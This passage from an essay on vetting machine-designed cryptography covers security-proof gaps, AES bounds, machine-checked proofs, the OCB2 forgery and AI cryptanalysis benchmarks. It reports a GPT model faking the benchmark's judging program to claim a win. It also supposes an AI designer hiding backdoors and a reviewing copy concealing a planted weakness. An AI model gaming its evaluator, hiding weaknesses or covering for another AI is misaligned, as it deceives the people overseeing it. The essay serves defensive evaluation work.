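If the forger asks for q hash values, the solver guesses right about once in q attempts. Reversing f could therefore take q times as long as forging a signature. Cryptographers call this factor the tightness gap, and they call a reduction with a large gap loose.

An attacker can compute hashes quickly, so q might be 2^60. If reversing 3072-bit RSA takes 2^128 steps, the proof guarantees only that forging takes about 2^128 ÷ 2^60 = 2^68 steps. Jean-Sébastien Coron later found a better reduction for RSA, in which the gap is roughly the number of signatures the forger sees. For a signer who issues 2^30 signatures, this guarantees that forging takes about 2^98 steps. To raise the guarantee to 2^128 steps, the signer would need an RSA key that takes about 2^158 steps to reverse.

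Nobody knows how to exploit the gap in this scheme, but gaps in other schemes have allowed real attacks. MQDSS, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, had a reduction that applied only in the limit as the parameters grew. Its designers chose parameter sizes based on the best known attacks and claimed 128 bits of security for one set. In 2019 Kales and Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature for that set in 2^95 operations. This did not contradict the proof, because the proof did not cover specific parameter sizes.

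FrodoKEM, a cautious lattice scheme, had a similar problem. Bernstein's *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, 2026) describes his attack on its smallest version. If people send 2^40 encrypted messages to one key, a large but currently feasible attack can decrypt one of them. The designers renamed that version and published a revised one.

The Blum-Blum-Shub random number generator has a reduction to factoring, which designers used to justify taking nine bits from each step with a 768-bit modulus. Koblitz and Menezes put these numbers into one of the best available theorems and found that it gave no security guarantee, because it covered only attackers whose running time was below a huge negative number.

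Lattice schemes have an extra guarantee: in 2005 Oded Regev proved that a method for solving random learning-with-errors problems would also solve the hardest cases of another lattice problem, using a quantum computer. Koblitz and Menezes report a tightness gap of 2^504 for one reasonable choice of parameters, so even a one-step method for learning with errors would give only a 2^504-step method for the other problem. A method that slow would be consistent with the other problem being hard.

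Bernstein, a long-standing critic of relying on lattices alone, adds that no such proof covers lattices as small as those in ML-KEM, whose dimension is at most 1024. A serious attempt in 2023 to write out a complete proof for small dimensions could not bring the dimension down to even close to 10,000. ML-KEM's documentation also describes the reduction from its main lattice problem to the scheme as loose, but gives no number.

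Elliptic curves have a much tighter guarantee of this kind. Suppose an attack finds n from nP for only one key in a thousand. Given any key nP, the attacker can add rP for a random r to get the random key (n + r)P. After about a thousand tries the attack should succeed, and subtracting r gives n. A curve therefore cannot have a trapdoor that recovers only some of the keys, which was one of Rijmen and Preneel's worries about ciphers. But the argument gives no evidence that the problem is hard, since it applies to P-256 whether or not the reports of a break are correct.

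### A correct proof from an easy problem

A reduction establishes that if a particular problem is hard, then the scheme is secure. If the problem is easy, the theorem is still true but doesn't show that the scheme is secure. A dishonest designer can build a scheme on a problem it has a secret way to solve and supply a correct proof, and reviewers who check only the proof will find nothing wrong.

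The problem a proof relies on can look hard and turn out to be easy. Solving systems of quadratic equations with many unknowns is NP-hard in general, but the designers of one public-key scheme relied on systems whose coefficients followed a particular distribution. Albrecht and colleagues found that these systems were far easier to solve. They recovered private keys in 5 minutes for one set of parameters and 30 minutes for another, although the designers had claimed at least 80 bits of security for both. Fouque and colleagues attacked an encryption scheme based on a new problem about common divisors and recovered keys in a few seconds at a claimed security level of 128 bits. The designers presumably made honest mistakes, but a dishonest designer could have published the same papers.

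When a proof assumes that a new problem is hard, public review of that problem can be slow because researchers gain little by attacking it. Koblitz and Menezes point out that solving such a problem may not break the scheme, since the reduction works in only one direction. The designers can then publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem. In 2001 Claus Schnorr identified the ROS problem, which had to be hard for his blind signature scheme to be secure when several signing sessions run at once. Researchers did not publish a fast algorithm for it until 2021. A machine could propose new problems much faster than people could study them.

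An established problem can also become easier when a designer adds structure to it. A 2012 paper claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for a structured form of learning with errors, assuming that problems on ideal lattices were hard. Bernstein says that no expert would now rely on ideal lattices, because a fast quantum attack has since broken a well-known encryption system based on them. ML-KEM uses a less structured kind of lattice, but the quantum algorithm that CIRG assessed also weakens the assumption that problems on those lattices are hard, without revealing any mistake in the proofs.

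### Why four rounds of AES defeat a simple differential attack

Fast ciphers like AES don't have reductions to long-studied mathematical problems. Their designers can instead prove bounds against particular attacks, and the proof of the best-known bound for AES requires only some counting.

An attacker encrypts two messages with a chosen difference. An S-box in the cipher is active if the two messages give it different inputs, and the attacker has to predict the difference in the outputs of each active S-box. For a given input difference to an active AES S-box, each output difference occurs for at most 4 of the 256 possible inputs, so each prediction succeeds with a probability of at most 4/256 = 2^−6.

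The number of active S-boxes depends on how AES spreads differences. The row shifts send the four bytes of a column to four different columns. The mixing step then acts on each column separately. If the two messages differ anywhere in a column, the number of differing bytes before mixing plus the number after it is at least five. The bound follows in three steps:

1. Choose a differing column in the mixing step of round 2. If p bytes differ before mixing and q differ after it, then p + q is at least 5.
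2. The p bytes came from p different columns in the mixing step of round 1, and the q bytes go to q different columns in the mixing step of round 3. At least five columns therefore differ in rounds 1 and 3 combined.
3. Each of those five columns has at least five differing bytes before and after mixing. In round 1, the bytes before mixing have just left active S-boxes, and the bytes after it are about to enter active S-boxes in round 2. The same holds for rounds 3 and 4. This gives at least 5 × 5 = 25 active S-boxes.

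If the predictions are independent, a complete pattern of differences over four rounds has a probability of at most (2^−6)^25 = 2^−150. Only 2^127 pairs of blocks have any given difference, so the chance that any of them follows the pattern is at most about one in eight million. The same count of 25 means that a linear attack relying on a single pattern over four rounds would need at least about 2^150 known messages.

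General-purpose optimisation programs can compute bounds like this. A cryptographer represents each byte by a 1 if it differs and a 0 if it doesn't, writes the mixing rule as inequalities, and uses the program to find the smallest number of active S-boxes. Reviewers could check a machine's proposal this way in an afternoon, using their own software.

The bound covers one exact pattern at a time, but many patterns can start and end with the same differences, and their probabilities add up. The bound also assumes that both messages use the same key. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich attacked all 14 rounds of AES-256 using keys with chosen differences between them, although well-designed systems don't give attackers such keys. The bound also doesn't cover the meet-in-the-middle attacks on seven rounds, which don't rely on one exact pattern.

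A designer can also meet the bound and add a backdoor of a different kind. BEA-1 had a good bound against differential attacks even though its hidden groups gave it a backdoor. A bound rules out one class of attack, and a machine designer given the list of bounds that reviewers compute can optimise its cipher to meet them.

### What a computer can check

Proof assistants are programs that check proofs one logical step at a time. Mathematicians mostly use Lean. Cryptographers also use EasyCrypt, which is designed for reductions. The user describes an attack as a game and gradually changes the rules until the attacker can win only by solving the hard problem that the scheme relies on. EasyCrypt checks how much each change could affect the attacker's chances. Researchers have used such tools on the lattice scheme Saber and the signature schemes XMSS and SPHINCS+.

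AI has greatly reduced the work of writing formal proofs. In 2006 researchers announced that a theorem prover, a program of 14,800 lines, had essentially reconstructed the proof for Full Domain Hash, but Koblitz and Menezes found that its output wasn't a reduction. Twenty years later, Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, as TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* describes. The proof is 13 million lines long.

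Users don't have to trust the language model that writes a machine-checked proof. If the model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*. This makes machine checking unusually well suited to cases where the designer may be dishonest.

Even when a computer checks a proof, people still have to understand the theorem. When Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Associated Press that he didn't understand it yet but that the computer was "way pickier than I am" (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). Mathematicians have known what the Riemann hypothesis means since 1859, but the security theorem for a new scheme may depend on pages of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them could make the proof useless.

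In *Breaking provably secure systems*, Lipton (2010) describes a colleague who was trying to prove a formula that supposedly meant his operating system leaked no information. Lipton showed him that the formula was true of any function. Reviewers can catch this kind of mistake by checking whether the theorem still holds for a scheme they know is broken, such as one that sends the message unencrypted. If it does, the theorem does not establish security.

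An assumption inside the theorem can also be false. A 2016 proof for the signature scheme XMSS-T required a function with no output that comes from exactly one input. Chris Peikert noticed that about 37% of a random function's possible outputs come from exactly one input. A proof assistant would have accepted the requirement as a premise. The same mistake was already in the proof for SPHINCS+, and an easy repair increased the tightness gap by a factor of 2^60 in one example.

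The theorem may also describe a scheme that differs from the one people use. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a security proof for a method that Bluetooth devices use to agree on a key. Each device sends the other a point (x, y) on P-256, and both display a six-digit number so that their owner can check that nobody has tampered with the exchange. In Lindell's version the number depended on both coordinates of each point, but real devices used only the x-coordinates. In 2018 Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker could replace both y-coordinates with 0 without changing the displayed numbers. A quarter of the time, both devices would then agree on a key of 0. Checking Lindell's proof by computer would not have revealed that real devices computed the number differently.

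Errors can also enter when a design is implemented in code. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. The team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, and that people have to check the Lean statements by hand.

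*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest recent project to verify code, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem worked to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that, in a simplified model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 MB. They do not address the strength of ciphers, so a program that implements GEA-1 could have the same guarantee and still give its users only 40 bits of security.

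Even a correct theorem about the right code depends on the tools around it. The Ethereum Foundation lists what users of one Lean-verified system still have to trust, including the specification, the software that translates code into Lean, and any extra axioms. A dishonest designer could add the desired conclusion as an axiom, but reviewers can easily check for this because Lean can print the axioms behind a theorem. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes, describes how testing a verified compression program revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that runs Lean programs.

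### The mistake in OCB2

OCB2 uses a block cipher such as AES to encrypt a message and add a tag, a short code that shows whether anyone has altered the message. Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof, and it became an international standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that an attacker could forge a message after seeing a single encryption.

In the simplest case, the attack takes only a few lines of algebra. E(…) is the block cipher with the user's key, and ⊕ is XOR. L is a secret value that OCB2 computes from a public number sent with the message, and z is a public constant that records the length of a full block. Addition in OCB2's arithmetic is XOR, so 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L.

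| | Two-block message (M₁, M₂) | One-block message (M₁) |
|---|---|---|
| First encrypted block | 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M₁) | M₁ ⊕ E(2L ⊕ z) |
| Second encrypted block | M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ z) | none |
| Tag | E(12L ⊕ M₁ ⊕ M₂) | E(6L ⊕ M₁) |

1. The attacker obtains the encryption of a two-block message whose first block is z and whose second block the attacker knows. The first encrypted block is C = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ z). XORing the second encrypted block with M₂ gives E(4L ⊕ z).
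2. The attacker sends the recipient a one-block message, C ⊕ z, with the original public number and the tag E(4L ⊕ z).
3. The recipient XORs C ⊕ z with E(2L ⊕ z) to decrypt it, which gives 2L ⊕ z. The correct tag for that message is E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ z) = E(4L ⊕ z), so the recipient accepts the forgery.

Rogaway's proof relied on an earlier theorem about masking a block cipher with multiples of L. The theorem requires a scheme to use each multiple in only one of two ways, XORing it into the data either both before and after encryption or only before. The table shows that OCB2 uses 2L in both ways. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) traced the attacks to this violation.

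Inoue and Minematsu were rereading OCB2's security proof for educational purposes and at first tried to repair what looked like a tiny gap. Within three weeks of their announcement, other researchers had found how to decrypt whole messages. The related schemes OCB1 and OCB3 are unaffected, and the researchers proposed repairs for OCB2 that they could prove secure.

Machine checking would almost certainly have caught the error. A proof assistant would have required a proof that OCB2 met the earlier theorem's condition, and no such proof exists. The forgery shows that OCB2's security theorem was false, so no sound checker could have accepted a proof of it. The error would have survived only if the checker's users had also made a mistake, such as entering the earlier theorem as an axiom without its condition.

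Other schemes besides OCB2 have had flawed security proofs. Koblitz and Menezes list ten notable proofs with errors, seven of them from the leading conferences Crypto and Eurocrypt. The error in the proof for OAEP, a widely used way to prepare messages for RSA encryption, went unnoticed for seven years. Koblitz and Menezes blame the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers aren't expected to read. A dishonest designer could hide a deliberate error in such an appendix and call it an accident if anyone noticed.

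### The dispute over provable security

Koblitz and Menezes began their criticism in 2004 with a paper later published as *Another look at "provable security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2007). They argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often had limited relevance to cryptography and led to confusing papers. They prefer to call a reduction an "argument" because people who hear "proof" tend to expect certainty and may stop looking for attacks.

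Goldreich (2006) responded in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, calling their claims "utterly wrong" and accusing them of basic philosophical errors. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, a post on the blog *in theory* responding to a later article by Koblitz, argued that a statement is hardly more likely to be correct without a proof, and that schemes designed by intuition won't resist more attacks than schemes whose designers define the attacks and prove that the scheme withstands them. Damgård, in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, argued that theorists and practitioners should both think harder about what a proof means in practice.

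The critics and defenders of proofs disagree less than their language suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs rule out some attacks, which lets testers concentrate on the rest, and that they force designers to be precise. Their examples show that a proof can fail to protect users, but they don't show that the same schemes would have been safer without one.

When a machine designs a primitive, computer checking of the proof largely answers the complaint about faulty reasoning. The complaints about assumptions, definitions and tightness gaps become more serious, because a designer that cannot hide a weakness in the reasoning will try to hide it in one of these instead.

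### What to demand of a machine designer

Users should ask for a machine-checked reduction to an old problem that many people have tried to solve. The problem should be in its standard form, with parameters in the range researchers have studied. The designer should state the tightness gap as a number and choose parameters large enough to cover it. For example, a 128-bit guarantee with a gap of 2^40 requires an underlying problem with 168 bits of security.

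Outsiders should write the theorem's statement, preferably with definitions that cryptographers already use, before the machine starts work. They can then run the checker themselves, look for extra axioms and confirm that the theorem fails for schemes they know are broken.

A tight, checked security proof would greatly reduce the value of the designer's secret knowledge. Suppose a machine proposes a replacement for OCB2 with such a proof, which reduces the scheme's security to that of AES. Even if the machine had a secret attack on AES, that attack would already threaten everyone who uses AES, so the new scheme would give the machine little extra advantage. Any other weakness would have to involve something the theorem leaves out, such as how long decryption takes.

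A problem that has been studied for decades can still be broken, as many people now suspect has happened with P-256. A new cipher to replace AES could not be required to have a security reduction to such a problem, because ciphers with reductions to problems like factoring are too slow for most uses. Reviewers of a fast new cipher would have to rely on bounds on known types of attack and on sustained attempts to break it.

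## Public review and organised attack, by people and by AI

Cryptographers organise attempts to break new designs mainly through open competitions. In 1997 NIST invited anyone in the world to propose a replacement for DES. Fifteen ciphers met its requirements, which included a full public specification and an explanation of the design. The teams attacked one another's ciphers. NIST cut the field to five and in 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgian cryptographers, as AES.

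Competitors are keen to find flaws in each other's ciphers, since each one broken improves the chances of the rest. Other cryptographers broke MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it. Outsiders also have a reason to look for attacks, because breaking a leading candidate can establish a researcher's reputation.

NIST later ran similar contests for hash functions (SHA-3), for ciphers that suit small devices, and for post-quantum schemes. *CryptanalysisBench*, a July 2026 test of AI models, draws on the candidates from all four. The losers dropped out as follows:

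| Competition | In round one | In round two | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 10 | 4 | none |
| SHA-3 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| Lightweight ciphers | 24 | 22 | 9 |
| Post-quantum | 37 | 15 | 11 |

Researchers have published practical attacks on 51 of these 182 schemes, and 49 of those were out of the process by the end of round two. The other two, Rainbow and SIKE, lasted longer. The process therefore seems to remove most weak designs early, although few people keep studying a scheme after it loses.

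### Two late breaks

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists in the post-quantum competition. Its public key is a list of quadratic equations, and its secret key is a layered structure that makes them easy to solve. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to expose a layer by solving much smaller systems of equations than the designers had thought necessary. His program recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about 53 hours on a laptop.

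SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on a key, got even further. NIST advanced it to a fourth round in July 2022, and Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it before the end of the month. A SIKE secret is a path through a network of elliptic curves. In the smallest version, one party's path has 137 steps with three choices at each, which gives 3^137 ≈ 2^217 possible paths. Each party also publishes where its secret path sends certain points, so that both can arrive at the same key. Castryck and Decru used these points and a theorem from 1997 to test whether the first part of a guessed path is correct. Testing each step separately takes only about 3 × 137 = 411 guesses. Their program took about an hour on one processor core.

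The idea behind SIKE had been public since 2011, and the theorem for even longer, but few people knew both subjects well enough to connect them.

Researchers had already found signs of weakness in both schemes. Beullens had published a better attack on Rainbow, and others had shown that SIKE's extra points were dangerous in unusual versions of the scheme. HAWK, too, had survived several attacks that came very close to breaking it. A run of near misses ought to lower confidence in a scheme even if it survives them all, although Universiteit Leiden (2026) says that researchers gain confidence with each attack a scheme survives.

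### What survival is evidence of

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people should have confidence in a scheme only if it has survived scrutiny, not merely because it has no known attacks. A scheme can easily have no known attacks because nobody capable has looked for them.

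Prizes are one way to get people to look for weaknesses, but an unclaimed prize is weak evidence that a scheme is secure. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of SIKE, which the new attack did in about six minutes. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi offered prizes for breaking scaled-down versions of McEliece, an old and respected encryption scheme. It numbered each challenge by the work a crude brute-force attack would take, in powers of two. When the contest closed in May 2024, the hardest one solved was number 83. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes an attack that Saarinen found through experiments with AI, which solves number 252 in about six minutes on a laptop. The attack works only for particular parameters and doesn't threaten the standardised version of McEliece.

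How strongly surviving public review suggests that a proposal is sound depends on how likely reviewers were to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose one proposal in five has a serious weakness, and reviewers would find it 90% of the time. If a proposal survives review, the chance that it is weak falls from 20% to about 2.4%. Now suppose the designer chose the weakness because reviewers don't know the attack, so they would find it only 5% of the time. Survival then lowers the chance from 20% to about 19%.

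A competition therefore protects well against honest mistakes but poorly against a designer who knows much more than the reviewers. Longer competitions are more useful because reviewers learn new attacks, though catching up with the designer can take 16 years, as it did with DES.

### When the designer's record counts

A design's survival under public attack reveals little about whether its designer knows a secret weakness, so reviewers also consider who the designer is. After the Dual EC affair, NIST asked a panel of outside experts to examine how it made cryptographic standards. The panel reported in 2014 that NIST needed more cryptographers of its own, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST adopted a more open written process in 2016, though US law still requires it to consult the NSA. These reforms make it easier to find out where a design came from,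 but they don't help reviewers recognise an attack that only the designer knows.

The NSA's next proposals, two ciphers for small devices called Simon and Speck, met a harsher reception. The agency published them in June 2013, the month of the first Snowden stories, and then tried to have them added to an international standard through ISO. The original paper gave little of the reasoning behind the ciphers and no analysis of their security. The NSA published longer design notes in 2017, but critics found them inadequate. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate who later helped write *CryptanalysisBench*, told Reuters that he didn't trust the designers. In April 2018 the ISO committee dropped both ciphers.

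The delegates may have rejected two good ciphers. Nobody had broken Simon or Speck at the time, and nobody has since. The best attacks that *CryptanalysisBench* lists on their smallest versions reach 23 of Simon's 32 rounds and 14 of Speck's 22, and even these would take too much computation to run.

The decision was still reasonable, because users lost little by it. ISO added another small, fast cipher, LEA, to the same standard in 2019. Reviewers should apply the same rule to a machine's proposal while good alternatives exist. If the designer has knowledge that they lack and doesn't fully explain its choices, they can refuse the design without finding an attack. However, the rule works only when committees apply it, and another part of ISO adopted Simon and Speck for radio tags later in 2018.

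### How well AI models review

Human reviewers are scarce, and AI could examine far more designs than they can. *CryptanalysisBench* is the broadest public test of how well AI does this. It contains 191 schemes, of which 49 have known practical breaks. The other 142 mostly have none, so the benchmark also includes weakened versions of them.

Each task is a game, such as recovering a cipher's secret key from a separate program that encrypts whatever the model sends it. The model can read the cipher's source code and has two hours to write an attack that runs without help. The benchmark then runs the attack against fresh keys. In some games, the attack has to identify which of two messages a program encrypted, and guessing would be right half the time. The benchmark runs 20 rounds of these games and requires at least 17 wins, which guessing would achieve about once in 776 attempts.

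| Model | Broken, of 49 with known breaks | Broken in at least one version, of the other 142 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 |

The scores in the first column, 65% to 86%, overstate how well the models would do on a new design. About a fifth of those successes exploited bugs in the code. Many of the attacks were probably also described in the models' training data. The Claude models immediately identified FEAL-4 as a cipher famous for being broken. On another scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that attacks existed but that it had to work from first principles. This makes it hard to tell whether a model derived an attack or remembered it.

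The best attack on the signature scheme AIMer is too recent for the models to have read about, so AIMer provides a partial check on whether they can do their own cryptanalysis. That attack recovers a secret from 11 outputs of the scheme's core function, and none of the models reproduced it. Two of them devised a simpler method that needs about 24 outputs and uses a trick that isn't in the published paper. These two were clearly doing their own cryptanalysis, though not as well as the human experts.

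Across the 142 schemes, the models broke 14 at full strength. Ten of these had faulty code and two had vague specifications. The remaining two had real design flaws that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had reported:

- SpoC, a cipher that also detects tampering, skips a scrambling step when the message is empty. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found that two requests, one of them with an empty message, reveal its whole internal state. An attacker can run the scrambling backwards from there to get the key.
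- KINDI, a post-quantum encryption scheme, omits a standard safety check because its designers had proved it unnecessary. Their proof relied on the claim that no two encrypted texts give the same result. Mythos 5 found that small changes to the text often leave the result the same, and used this to recover the secret key.

A new primitive has no published attacks for these models to recall, so the AIMer, SpoC and KINDI cases are the best guide to how the models would review one. The models can find serious flaws that people have missed, at least in designs that few people have studied closely.

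Other researchers have had similar results with recently published work. In *AI grinding*, Olejnik describes using AI to examine a scheme for computing on encrypted data that a cryptography journal had just published, and finding a flaw the same day. The scheme hides its secrets with random noise, but the encoding cancels out a family of permitted noise, and anyone can then compute the secret key from the public key. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, reports failures in eight published constructions. One is a commitment scheme, which is supposed to lock its user into one message. Its checking rule allows a multiplier of zero, which reduces the equation being checked to 0 = 0, so the user can claim to have committed to any message.

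### The checking bottleneck

AI produces bad attacks as well as good ones, and Olejnik says that discarding the bad ones is the hard part. An attack that can be run, like those on HAWK-256 and 13 rounds of LEA, is easy to check. The attack on seven-round AES can't be run, so two researchers needed nearly a month to check what Claude had found in a week. Anthropic says its staff spent several hundred hours in total learning the field, checking the attack and writing the paper.

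Outside experts may still be unsure of a result. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green questions how much of the claimed speed-up would survive if someone worked out every detail. He thinks checking is now the bottleneck, because models are better at producing plausible results than real ones.

False claims by people take time to check too. In 2024 a researcher announced a quantum attack on lattice problems, and reviewers quickly found a fatal flaw. Schneier praised this as peer review working as it should in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024). But few reviewers can do this work, and AI could produce far more claims than they can handle.

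AI can also help with the checking. In June 2026 four researchers published an attack that they said would recover HAWK keys in polynomial time if four unproved assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days and a few hundred prompts getting models from Anthropic and OpenAI to build the attack in small steps, testing each one. One part of the attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of size 8, but in none of 51 trials at size 16. When the size doubled, a quantity that controls the number of attempts needed grew about 360-fold, far too fast for a polynomial-time attack. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption and published his refutation ten days after the paper appeared. Cong Ling, who co-wrote the paper, later acknowledged that colleagues using AI had shown that an assumption was invalid.

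Designers can make checking easier by publishing scaled-down versions of a primitive, as HAWK's designers did with HAWK-256. An attack that would take 2^100 steps on the full-size scheme may run in an afternoon on the small one. Scaling down can also mislead reviewers. Some of the models' successful attacks in *CryptanalysisBench* exploited flaws that the scaling had introduced, such as a shortened hash function that ignored the end of the message.

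The program that judges an attack has to be out of the model's reach. In an early version of the benchmark, a GPT model set up a fake copy of the program that held the secrets. The copy reported a win, and the benchmark accepted it.

### When AI reviews an AI's design

If a copy of the model that designed a primitive reviews it, the copy will draw on roughly the same knowledge of attacks. It can still catch mistakes, as when one copy of Claude revived the idea behind the HAWK attack after another had rejected it. But an honest designer will already have removed most of the weaknesses that a copy could find. If the designer planted a weakness, a copy with the same aims might find it and not report it.

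A different but weaker model may not know the attack that breaks the design it is reviewing, which is the problem NBS had with DES. More computing time makes up for some of the difference. With 16 hours per task instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 known-broken schemes, up from 42, and it broke SIKE after almost nine hours. However, the extra time mostly helped it finish attacks it had already thought of. In about 49 of the 57 tasks it solved only in the longer run, it had already found the weakness during the shorter one.

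Waiting for better reviewers may help more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, broke nine of the 49 schemes. Sonnet 5, tested the following July, broke 37. If a primitive isn't in use yet, people can wait a year or two for the next generation of models to attack it before adopting it. The designer will also learn more in that time, but can't use that knowledge to change a design that is already published.

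Using several unrelated models also helps, though less than one might expect. If the five models in *CryptanalysisBench* had failed independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given scheme would be 17/49 × 13/49 × 12/49 × 12/49 × 7/49, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, all five would probably not have missed any of the same schemes, but they missed three of the 49. The models don't necessarily share blind spots, because all three schemes need long, complicated attacks that would be hard for anyone to write in two hours. But a user who multiplies the models' failure rates together will badly overestimate how safe a primitive is.

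The models differ in useful ways. The Claude models tended to recall attacks from the literature, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 tended to work from the source code or hand the problem to a general equation solver. Together the five models broke 46 schemes, four more than the best one broke alone. Saarinen also finds it extremely useful to have models from different companies check each other's work. But those models may still have been trained on the same sabotaged material, and none has access to an attack that only the designer knows.

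### Testing the reviewers

To estimate how much a reviewer misses, users can plant weaknesses in some designs, as BEA-1's designers did in theirs, and have it review those designs mixed in with sound ones. If it finds all of 30 planted weaknesses, users can be about 95% confident that it would catch at least 90% of weaknesses like these, because a reviewer that catches 90% would find all 30 only about 4% of the time. The test needs sound designs because a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by calling every design broken.

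Planted weaknesses also give a dishonest reviewer a reason to report flaws, because if it can't tell which design is the real target, it risks being caught whenever it stays silent about one. The test needs fresh designs, as a model will recognise famous ones like FEAL-4. Models can also notice how a task is set up. When the *CryptanalysisBench* researchers left a paper describing the attack among the files for one scheme, Sonnet 5 called it a leaked solution and avoided using it.

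The detection rate applies only to weaknesses like the planted ones. People can plant only weaknesses they understand, so even a perfect score is little evidence that reviewers would find an attack known only to the designer. Rival AI companies could extend the test by planting weaknesses based on their own unpublished attacks, but they would have to reveal those attacks to whoever marks the results.

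### Who gets to use the strongest models

Independent review also depends on access to the models. The *CryptanalysisBench* team couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work. It could test Mythos 5 only because some of its members work at Anthropic. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in December 2026 are likely to make access even harder.

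Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic complied by shutting off access for everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*. A lasting ban on foreign users would exclude many of the best reviewers. At least five of the 21 members of CIRG, the group that assessed Anthropic's lattice papers, work in Singapore, Switzerland, France or Germany.

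Saarinen argues that researchers need powerful open models that no company or government controls. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without permission, and its developer can't watch what a reviewer does with it, but it was the weakest of the five models tested. Chris Peikert proposes giving academics the companies' strongest models, which would further narrow the gap between academics and companies. A reviewer who uses the designer's model still has to worry that it will conceal weaknesses, so academics would need access to models from several companies.

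Companies reasonably worry that a model able to review ML-KEM could also help someone attack it. That worry is much weaker for a new primitive that doesn't protect anything yet. They could let vetted researchers use their models to attack such designs freely, while keeping the safeguards for algorithms already in use.

### Publishing the attacks that failed

Researchers usually publish only the attacks that work. If a company announces breaks of three schemes, outsiders can't tell whether a hundred others resisted serious attacks or whether nobody tried to break them. Peikert wrote in a November 2026 article that this uncertainty "muddies decisions about which schemes to trust" and could drive people away from sound ones, according to Coin Insider.

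CIRG has requested a record of failed attacks and the effort behind them, which would reduce that uncertainty. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattice schemes, which the group called meaningful evidence that these schemes are secure against quantum computers. The group's statement gives no figure for the effort involved, so it is hard to know how much weight the failure deserves. In an announcement reproduced by Zvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic also said it had tried and failed to extend its new lattice attack to widely used schemes, again without saying how hard it had tried.

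A useful record would name the model and give its instructions, the computing time, the ideas it tried and how far each one got. A bare list of failures would hide near misses, such as the dozens of tasks that Mythos 5 failed in the two-hour *CryptanalysisBench* runs even though it had already found the weakness. Naskrecki's paper sets a good example by including three targets that yielded no attack and stating what security they do and don't offer.

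Companies could exaggerate their efforts, or leave out an attempt that succeeded. To limit this, a company could publish a hash of its complete log as soon as the work ends and release the log later, which would show that nobody had edited it in between. It should add random data before hashing, so that nobody can test guesses about the contents against the hash. According to Zvi's timeline, the entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a plain hash of the title of Anthropic's lattice paper on 29 November, and someone had worked out the title by the next morning. A hash can't show that the company logged everything, so outsiders should also repeat a sample of the attempts.

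A company might reasonably delay publishing a detailed list of attacks that nearly worked against an algorithm already in use, because the list could show attackers where to start. If nobody has adopted a machine-designed primitive yet, its designer and reviewers can publish everything immediately, and potential users can refuse to consider it until they do.

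## Combining schemes from different designers

A user who can't rule out a hidden weakness in a primitive can still use it by combining it with another, so that an attacker has to break both. Browsers already do this when they agree on a key with a web server, because their engineers wanted protection from quantum computers but did not fully trust the new lattice schemes. The same constructions would work for a machine-designed primitive, but they depend on conditions that a dishonest designer could exploit, and they help much less if both schemes can fail for the same reason.

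### One key from two secrets

The most common hybrid combines ML-KEM-768, the middle size of ML-KEM, with X25519, a key exchange on Curve25519. In X25519, the browser and server pick secret numbers a and b and send each other the points aG and bG, where G is a fixed point. Both can then compute abG, whose x-coordinate is their shared secret. In ML-KEM, the browser sends a public key, and the server uses it to encrypt a random value from which both sides compute a second shared secret.

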